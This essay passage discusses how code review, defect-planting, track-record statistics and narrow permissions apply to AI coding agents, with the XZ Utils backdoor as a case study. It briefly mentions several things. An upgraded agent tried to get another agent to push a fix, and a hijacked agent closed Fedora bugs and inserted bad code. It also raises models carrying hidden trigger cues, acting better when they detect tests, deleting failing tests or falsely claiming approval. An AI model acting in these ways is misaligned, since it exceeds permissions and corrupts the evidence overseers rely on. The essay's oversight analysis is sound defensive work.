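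Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend runs opposite to the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. The two trends are compatible because the papers measure different things. *Habituation at the Gate* studies reviews, so it can't include pull requests that nobody reviewed. The periods also overlap only slightly, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when unreviewed merges begin to fall. New reviewers also keep arriving, and if enough do, the number of careful reviews can grow even if each reviewer starts out careful and slowly relaxes.

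Reviewing more changes less closely could catch a larger or smaller share of serious defects. Suppose reviewers looked at half of all agent-written changes in 2025 and caught 60% of the serious defects in them, or 30% of all serious defects. If they now look at 86% of the changes but catch only 40% of the serious defects in those, they catch about 34% of the total, slightly more than before. If they caught less than 35% of the defects in the changes they looked at, the total would fall below 30%. Nobody has measured these detection rates, so the fall in unreviewed merges doesn't show that oversight has improved.

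The person who had set the agent to work was the only reviewer for about 40% of agents' pull requests, roughly twice the human share. Some of the newly reviewed changes may therefore have had a reviewer who already believed the agent had understood the task. Agarwal and colleagues also found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even per line of code.

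It is hard to tell from speed alone how closely reviewers looked. Li, Zhang and Hassan found that projects closed Codex's pull requests about ten times faster than human ones, and they asked whether reviewers had looked closely enough. But projects also closed rejected pull requests from most agents faster than those from people, and these quick rejections may be good reviewing, since a maintainer can sometimes recognize a bad patch in a minute.

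### Longer queues

Reviewers may also look less closely because they have more to read. At Meta, for instance, the number of code changes per developer grew by half in a year. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happens to review when companies adopt AI, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how review changed at companies that had just adopted them with how it changed over the same months at companies that hadn't yet.

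In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 companies, coding agents increased engineers' lines of code by 30% and their pull requests by 23%, but Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in finished tasks. They attribute the gap to code review, because reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers commented more.

A revised version from November covers 655 companies up to August 2026. It found that pull requests grew by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%, while bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report that appears to describe the same research, reports that review time rose by 49%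 and requests for revision nearly doubled.

This doesn't fit with widespread rubber-stamping. Woodruff, a software writer, had argued that most teams respond to a flood of AI code by approving it without proper review, but he withdrew the claim a few days later, after reading the paper. He still suspects that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, and he points out that bug reports are very different from production failures, which the paper doesn't measure.

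The longer times don't show that people read more carefully either. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that review labor rose by 43.4%. If that estimate is comparable with the others, labor grew almost exactly as fast as lines of code, so reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before. Much of the additional time must then have been spent waiting for a reviewer to start or an author to respond. On these figures, the average company kept up its scrutiny by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

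That can't go on indefinitely, and not everyone can review everything. In the same data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find a similar limit in data from public projects and app stores. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they estimate that AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human work, so producing more code without more human effort adds relatively little finished software.

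Managers will want faster review because the projected gain in output is large. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff describes it, projects that software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A five-year projection is very uncertain. Woodruff warns that better tools and careless approvals both shorten the time to approval, so a manager who tracks only that time can't tell which one shortened it.

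### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft about that pressure. They interviewed 24 people, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, though each person saw only some of the questions.

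| Experience while reviewing | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Someone merged the change before the reviewer got to it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

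The last row is the only one where the difference between "more" and "less" could easily be due to chance. 56% of respondents agreed that review drains them more than it used to, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a target of three merged pull requests a week, which rewards authors for speed but doesn't reward reviewers for being careful.

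These answers are memories and impressions, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, reviewers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so I take seriously the 35% who say they often review less thoroughly than they would like. The result is also compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because a change can wait two days and attract several comments but still be read in a hurry.

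Some of the change is deliberate. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward larger matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said that AI tools now handle many of the small problems. A reviewer who stops correcting variable names and instead asks whether the feature should exist will leave fewer inline comments without paying less attention. This could also explain the 22% fall, although the surveys were done a year later, at a single company.

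But shifting attention to design won't protect against every kind of fault. The login change in the earlier example has a sensible purpose and an ordinary design, but it runs two checks in the wrong order. A reviewer who looks only at the larger questions could easily approve it.

Reviewers also find it harder to decide which code they can review less closely. One interviewee used to review a colleague's code less rigorously if it usually worked. Now that anyone might have submitted an agent's output, the interviewee reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. This is a sensible response to knowing less about who wrote the code, but it takes time that the reviewer could have spent on riskier changes.

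Among respondents, 82% had used AI in their own reviews, and most thought it improved both quality and speed. Yet those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who hadn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, so the tools may not be causing the difficulty.

AI review may also encourage the complacency that Parasuraman and his colleagues observed. In the survey, 57% of those who answered about AI-generated comments used them to understand a change or to guide their attention. This saves time when the AI points to the right places, but when it misses a fault, the reviewer may not look at the code that contains it. As a precaution, reviewers could read the riskiest file before they open the AI's comments, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

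### Rotation, audits and smaller changes

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the agents' changes. They haven't tested this. It makes sense when one person does most of the reviewing, but if ten engineers each review 20 agent-written changes a week, swapping assignments leaves everyone with 20. Rotation also replaces reviewers who know the code with reviewers who don't. As a compromise, teams could rotate reviewers within the group that knows each part of the system, or rotate tasks, so that an engineer reviews for an hour and then does something else. The research on vigilance supports breaks better than it supports a change of reviewer.

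Their second proposal is that when a reviewer approves many changes in a row, another person should audit some of them. This is also untested, and a long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 3% of changes contain a serious defect, even a perfect reviewer will often correctly approve 30 in a row. If the original reviewer catches half of the serious defects, about 1.5% of the approved changes still contain one. An auditor who also catches half would have to reread about 130 approved changes to find one missed defect, which takes more than 40 hours at 20 minutes each.

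Audits are therefore a slow way to measure one person's attention. They become more practical when auditors choose riskier changes, as Anthropic does when it checks Claude's approvals. Engineers may also review more carefully if they know that someone may reread their approvals. But if the auditors are as busy as the reviewers, they too can end up approving changes without reading them closely.

Yu and colleagues' third idea is to show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside any defects later found in the code they approved. The defect data are essential because, without them, reviewers might reject a few sound changes just to bring the rate down.

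More evidence supports keeping changes small, though it is observational and predates AI coding tools by years. SmartBear, which sells code review software, studied reviews at Cisco, the networking company. Reviewers did best with changes of 200 to 400 lines and lost concentration after about 90 minutes. SmartBear didn't assign changes of different sizes at random, so the large changes may have differed in other ways. The finding is still plausible, and limiting the size of changes takes little effort now that an agent can split them.

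But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code. If a 600-line change has a 3% chance of containing a serious defect, each of six 100-line pieces has about a 0.5% chance. The reviewer now makes six decisions, nearly all of them approvals, and Wolfe's results suggest that people search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. Some faults also appear only when the pieces are combined. The team can reduce both problems by giving all six pieces to the same reviewer and asking them to review the whole change at the end.

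The developers Newman and colleagues studied favored other remedies. They found it most useful when the company gave people time for review and wrote down the knowledge AI tools need, and when authors and tools did more of the checking before a colleague saw the change. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to revise their code with an AI reviewer before submitting it. These recommendations are based on what developers said helped them, so a trial could still show that they save time without catching more defects. But they reduce the reviewer's work, whereas rotation and audits shift it between people or add to it.

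Sending fewer changes to people could also help. If a system like Meta's can safely approve routine changes, defects will be more common among the changes people review. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 30 of which contain a serious defect, and automated review handles 600 of them, including three of the defective ones. Serious defects then appear in nearly 7% of the changes people review, up from 3%. By Wolfe's reasoning, this should improve the remaining reviews, although Meta hasn't reported whether it did.

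### Planted defects

Airports deal with rare targets by adding artificial ones. Software in many X-ray machines occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag. The machine notifies the screener that the threat was artificial when they report it, or that they missed it when they don't. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, and their supervisors learn how many they catch.

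Laboratory experiments give this method some support. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses when targets were rare. Most failed, but a short burst of practice worked when targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They then kept up their performance for a while when targets became rare again. The practice had made them more willing to say that a target was there, which also produces more false alarms, but it hadn't improved their eyesight or skill. In code review, the false alarms would be comments on code that has nothing wrong with it.

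There appears to be no published trial of planted defects in a company's everyday code review. A company could run one by adding a few artificial pull requests, each with a known fault, to the normal queue and having the review tool withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides. It should never put a fault into a real change and rely on someone to remove it later. Reviewers should know that the program exists, but not which changes are artificial. The Linux maintainers who received the University of Minnesota's flawed patches hadn't agreed to take part, and the resulting dispute took far more of their time than the patches did.

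Planted defects have a large advantage over the other remedies because they measure the detection rate directly. An approval rate can rise because code has improved or because reviewers have relaxed, but if the planted defects stay equally difficult, a fall in the share caught is strong evidence that reviewers are looking less closely. A company could use the same method to test whether rotation, breaks or smaller changes help. It could also learn how far to trust approval records, since a reviewer who has stopped looking closely makes any author's record seem cleaner than it is.

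The measurements need to cover whole teams. If one reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted defects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which is too wide a range to judge that person by. With 200 planted defects across a team of ten, the range narrows to about seven percentage points on either side. At 20 minutes each, 200 reviews would take the team about 67 hours, so most companies would have to spread them over several months.

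The faults must also resemble the ones that matter. Reviewers who learn to expect a reversed comparison or a misspelled variable may get good at finding only those. Since AI models often leave out rules that nobody stated, some of the artificial changes should contain code that is correct line by line but lacks a necessary check, such as one for suspended accounts.

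## How a track record should change trust

A company can use planted defects to measure how well its reviewers are doing, but it also has to judge the authors. For example, it has to decide how closely to check the next change from an agent that has made 300 changes without causing trouble. In the decision rule, a good record lowers p, the chance of a serious defect, and so weakens the case for human review.

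### Updating the estimate

Suppose that 3% of the changes a company has received from similar agents contained a serious defect. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a new agent, but the company also has to decide how quickly to abandon it. A standard method, the beta-binomial rule, treats the starting estimate as an imaginary earlier record with *a* defective changes and *b* sound ones, written Beta(a, b). If the agent then makes n changes and k of them are defective, the new estimate is

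(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With a = 3 and b = 97, the company starts as if it had already seen 100 of the agent's changes, three of them defective. If the next 300 changes are all clean, the estimated defect rate falls to 3/400, or 0.75%. If three of them are defective, it falls to 6/400, or 1.5%.

A larger imaginary record makes the estimate move more slowly:

| Size of the imaginary record | Starting estimate | After 300 clean changes | After 300 changes, 3 of them defective |
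|---|---|---|---|
| 10 changes (a = 0.3, b = 9.7) | 3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 changes (a = 3, b = 97) | 3% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 changes (a = 30, b = 970) | 3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

There is no formula for choosing the row. A company that has seen a dozen similar agents all end up near 3% has good reason to use the last row. If those agents ranged from 0.1% to 10%, it should give the new agent's own record more weight.

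The estimate can go straight into the decision rule. In the earlier example, reviewing an ordinary feature cost $40 and caught half of the defects, each of which would cost $5,000. That review stops being worthwhile when p falls below 1.6%. Starting from Beta(3, 97), an agent reaches that threshold after 88 clean changes, and each serious defect adds about 63 to the number required. The refund change costs $240 to review and risks $500,000, so p has to fall below about 0.1%. That takes more than 3,000 clean changes, or about 30 years at 100 refund changes a year. A good record can therefore end routine review of ordinary features fairly soon, but it makes almost no practical difference for code like the refund system.

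### What a clean record can prove

Sometimes a company wants a limit it can rely on rather than a best estimate. The rule of three gives one without any imaginary record. After n independent changes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (Independent means that the outcome of one change tells you nothing about the outcome of another.)

If 1% of an agent's changes were defective, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher defect rate would make such a run less likely, so 300 clean changes support an upper bound near 1% on the rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean changes. In general, n changes without a failure give a bound of about 3/n, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

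Drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that no trial patient suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Software testers have the same problem when a program passes every test. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives formulas that combine random test results with information about the program's inputs and prior assumptions about how likely it is to fail.

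The rule depends on the number of changes, so the length of a record means little by itself. An engineer whose agents open 3.5 pull requests a day would need about 34 working years to reach 30,000. Under Meta's daily caps, the clean 60 days that RADAR requires of a runbook could contain at most 600 changes at the lowest cap and 120,000 at the highest, which would give bounds of 1 in 200 and 1 in 40,000. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's coding agent was merging about 3,000 changes a week across all its runbooks, so the tool could reach 30,000 in ten weeks. But that record would mix the removal of unused code with much harder work, such as moving programs to a new framework.

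### When weak review flatters the author

Both formulas assume the company knows which changes were defective, but it knows only about the defects somebody found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes are defective, and that the company records only the defects its reviewers catch:

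| Out of 1,000 changes | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 50 | 50 |
| Defects on the agent's record | 30 | 15 |
| Recorded defect rate | 3% | 1.5% |
| Defects that reach users | 20 | 35 |

When the share of defects that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%, the agent looks twice as good although its code is the same, and 75% more defects reach users. If the company responds to the better record by halving review time, and the share caught halves again, the recorded defect rate falls to 0.75%. The company could keep cutting review in this way until almost none was left, and the agent's record would look almost perfect.

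The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Weak review also distorts comparisons between authors. If reviewers catch 60% of the defects in AI-written changes because they distrust the AI, but only 30% of those in a trusted colleague's changes, the AI will appear to have twice the colleague's defect rate even if the two rates are the same.

A company that knows its detection rate can estimate the true defect rate by dividing the recorded rate by it. If reviewers catch 30% of defects, a recorded rate of 1.5% implies a true rate of 5%. The company can estimate the detection rate by planting defects, but if reviewers catch six out of only 20, the agent's true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The rule of three needs the same correction. At a 30% detection rate, 300 changes with no recorded defect count as only 90 perfectly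 checked ones, so the upper bound on the defect rate rises from 1% to 3.3%.

### Audits and late discoveries

To keep an agent's record accurate, a company can audit a random sample of the agent's changes, equally thoroughly each time. The sample has to include changes that skipped ordinary review, or the company will learn nothing about the code it trusts most. The auditors shouldn't know how good the agent's record is, and they need the same amount of time per change each year. If they get 20 minutes one year and 10 the next, a fall in the defects they find could mean either better code or weaker checking.

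Auditors find more defects per hour when they focus on riskier changes, but their raw results overstate the overall defect rate. The company can correct for this if it records how likely each change was to be chosen. If auditors check one in ten risky changes and one in 100 routine ones, each defect they find in a risky change represents about ten, and each one they find in a routine change represents about 100.

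Even a fairly large audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose auditors spend 100 hours on 300 changes and find three serious defects. If they catch half of the defects present, the best estimate of the defect rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%. A company will usually learn more by pooling audits of all its agents to track the defect rate over time than by trying to rank the agents.

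The record must also include defects found after release, listed under the change that caused them. Suppose that, in the table, half of the defects that reach users are found within a year. Adding them raises the recorded rate from 3% to 4% under careful review and from 1.5% to 3.25% under careless review. This halves the gap between the two, because careless review leaves more defects to find later.

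This takes time. The login fault took a month to surface, and until then that change would have counted as a success in the agent's record. A company could wait, say, 90 days before counting any change as clean. The wait matters most when output is growing quickly. If an agent's monthly output doubles every month, about half of all its changes are less than a month old, and many of their faults won't have appeared yet.

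### When the old record no longer applies

An agent's record applies to a particular model working with particular instructions, tools and permissions. A new model version may be better, but the old record doesn't show that it is. After one upgrade, for example, Anthropic's agent for investigating failures tried to have another agent push a fix.

The simplest response to a new version is to reset the count, which in the example would return the estimate from 0.75% to 3%. If the new version is closely related to the old one, the company could instead count each old change as a tenth of a change, which gives 3/130, or 2.3%. The tenth is a judgment, but the company can test it by having the new version redo a few hundred old tasks and checking the results without merging them. A small edit to a prompt may not justify a full reset, although one careless line in an instruction file can affect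 everything the agent writes. Companies also need suppliers to keep a model fixed under its version name, or they won't know when to reset.

Someone else can also start using a trusted account. In May 2026 a developer on Fedora, a version of Linux, found that an AI agent had been working through a contributor's account. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the agent had closed bug reports, posted fixes that didn't work and got bad code into Fedora's installer. The contributor said someone had stolen his login details. Fedora then withdrew the account's group privileges, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*. If the contributor was right, his past work was no evidence of how good the agent's work would be. A company should suspend the trust an account has earned as soon as it doubts who is using it.

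An agent's success on easy tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones. Suppose an agent makes 950 easy changes, one of them defective, and 50 hard ones, five of them defective. Its overall defect rate is 0.6%, but a team that gives it only hard tasks should expect 10%. The company therefore needs a separate count for each kind of task. An agent that has never changed the login system should start with the estimate for agents new to such code.

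**Shared flaws.** When copies of one model make similar changes, their outcomes aren't independent. If 300 copies apply the same edit in 300 places, the company has tested only one idea. When the overlap is less extreme, statisticians divide the number of changes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of changes in each batch and r measures how strongly outcomes within a batch go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With batches of ten and an r of 0.2, 300 changes count as about 107 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 2.8% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If one engineer forgets about suspended accounts, the team can check that engineer's work, but if a model does, every team that uses it may have the same fault, so the company should search all of their code and tighten review for all the copies.

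**Rare disasters.** Suppose one in 20,000 of an agent's changes causes a disaster costing $50 million. The average loss is $2,500 per change, far more than most reviews cost. Yet this agent has a 98.5% chance of making 300 changes without a disaster, so a clean run of that length barely distinguishes it from a perfectly safe agent. In such cases, the company should work from the upper bound instead of the average. It should also keep the controls that limit the loss, such as restricted access and a second approval, however good the record looks.

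### The XZ Utils backdoor

Relying on a track record means assuming that an author who has behaved well will keep behaving in much the same way. From 2021 to 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan exploited that assumption.

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 that added a small file of text-editor settings, then more patches that look harmless even in hindsight. Collin began merging Tan's work in February 2022.

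That spring, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in a new maintainer. Their email addresses appear almost nowhere else, so they were probably fake identities created to help Tan. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. By the end of June, he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

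By December 2022 Tan could merge code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that, as co-maintainer, he no longer needed anyone's approval. In March 2023 he published his first release and had an automated bug-finding service's reports sent to his own address. In June the project accepted a feature from Hans Jansen, a contributor who may also have been invented. The backdoor would later depend on that feature, and in July Tan switched it off in the bug-finding service's tests.

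In February 2024 Tan added the backdoor to the project inside binary test files, which people can't read as code. Compression tools often come with deliberately damaged files for testing, so these didn't stand out. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the release packages that Tan built and signed, so a reviewer who read every change to the shared code would never have seen it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

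Code review didn't catch the backdoor in XZ Utils. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins were using too much computing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting odd errors. Failed logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and warned other developers on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and nobody is known to have used it.

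### What Tan's record showed

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), Przymus and Durieux found malicious code in only eight of Tan's commits (recorded changes) to XZ Utils. They also found that most of Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which built credibility without attracting close scrutiny.

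Much of the work was good, too. Collin later reviewed it commit by commit, and his notes at Tukaani, the home of XZ Utils, mark most of it "OK". He fixed some ordinary mistakes along the way, including a memory leak and a copying error. So reviewers had been right about Tan's competence but had learned nothing about Tan's intent, because an attacker would also do good work to build a clean record.

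Under the rule of three, five hundred harmless patches would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful ones at 0.6%. But the rule works only if failures happen at random, and Tan chose when to fail. Another thousand clean patches would have lowered the bound to 0.2% without making the attack any less likely. The promotion made things worse, because a record built largely on documentation gave Tan control over releases, where a single bad file could do enormous damage.

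Security specialists have drawn different lessons from this. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in March 2025 described a policy of assuming that any commit could be malicious, and that others agreed. At a government meeting that July, participants stressed the importance of knowing who had developed the software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). Knowing who Tan was might well have stopped the attack. But a company that uses coding agents already knows which model wrote the code, and it can't predict from that what the model will do next.

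### What it means for AI

The XZ Utils backdoor is poor evidence that coding agents are waiting for a chance to attack. It is a single case, and whoever was behind it followed a plan for more than two years, which would be difficult for the many agents that start each task with no memory of the last one. But a model could still do harm without memory if something in its training led it to behave differently when a particular cue appeared. Its record would stay clean until the cue appeared, and then every copy could fail at once.

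A company can test a model in ways that nobody could have tested Tan, by running thousands of copies on artificial tasks, varying the circumstances and inspecting every step. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

AI also makes a track record much easier to build. An agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on February 1, 2026, and submitted 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Projects merged several of them, and the agent then cited those changes as proof of skill in emails asking maintainers for paid work. One email went to Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. Asking for work isn't an attack, but Socket warned that agents like this could prepare the way for attacks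 on important projects (CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026)). Maintainers can no longer assume that a long list of merged patches took years of effort.

Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of to the person who submits them, so that nobody earns trust for work a program did. This would help only when people disclose that they used the tool. It also conflicts with the colleague view, in which the submitter is the author. A project could resolve the conflict by keeping two records, one of how well the tool performs and one of how well the person checks its work and repairs what breaks.

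### Promotion or permission

When an open-source project promotes a contributor to maintainer, the new maintainer can usually merge many kinds of change for as long as they stay. Their own changes also tend to stop getting the review that built their track record. Projects have good reasons for this. Collin, for example, was overworked, and a co-maintainer who needed his approval for everything would have saved him little time. Promotions are also hard to reverse, because demoting a volunteer is an insult and may drive away the only person willing to help.

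None of this has to apply to an agent. A company can let it merge one kind of change without review and withdraw that permission the same day without offending anyone. A useful permission would specify the task, the model version and instructions, the files the agent may change, the number of changes it may merge per day, an expiry date and the conditions that end it early. An agent that has removed unused code 300 times without problems might then merge further removals on its own, but that record would not count toward permission to change the login system without review.

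Meta's runbooks come close to this, since each has its own record and Meta can pause or block any of them. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, to prevent automated changes to the testing system without human oversight. The XZ attack shows why that is sensible, because Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like added tests. But RADAR's AI reviewer treats added tests as a safe category. Binary files that no reviewer can read should go to a person who asks how they were made, whatever the author's record.

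Daily limits on merges are useful because defects take time to appear. Suppose one change in 1,000 is defective and each defect takes 30 days to surface. An agent that merges ten changes a day will probably have no undiscovered defects at any given time, while one that merges 2,000 will have about 60. A company that raises an agent's limit because of its good track record should therefore increase monitoring at the same time.

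An ordinary defect should raise the estimate by the amount the formula gives. But if an agent deletes a failing test or falsely claims that someone approved its work, the company should suspend the permission at once, because the agent has interfered with the evidence its record depends on.

The disadvantage of narrow permissions is that each record grows slowly. If an agent has made 300 clean changes, spread equally across ten kinds of task, each kind has only 30, and the bound for each is about 10% instead of 1%. The company can give some weight to related tasks, as with an earlier model version, but it will still review more changes than it would if it trusted the agent in general.

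Some permissions shouldn't depend on a track record. The XZ releases carried Tan's genuine signature, so they would pass signature checks. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two of three people to sign each release. It tests the mechanism in simulations but doesn't reconstruct the XZ attack. A second signature helps only if the second person builds the package independently or compares it with the shared code. If Collin had done either in February 2024, he might have noticed the altered script before anyone installed it.
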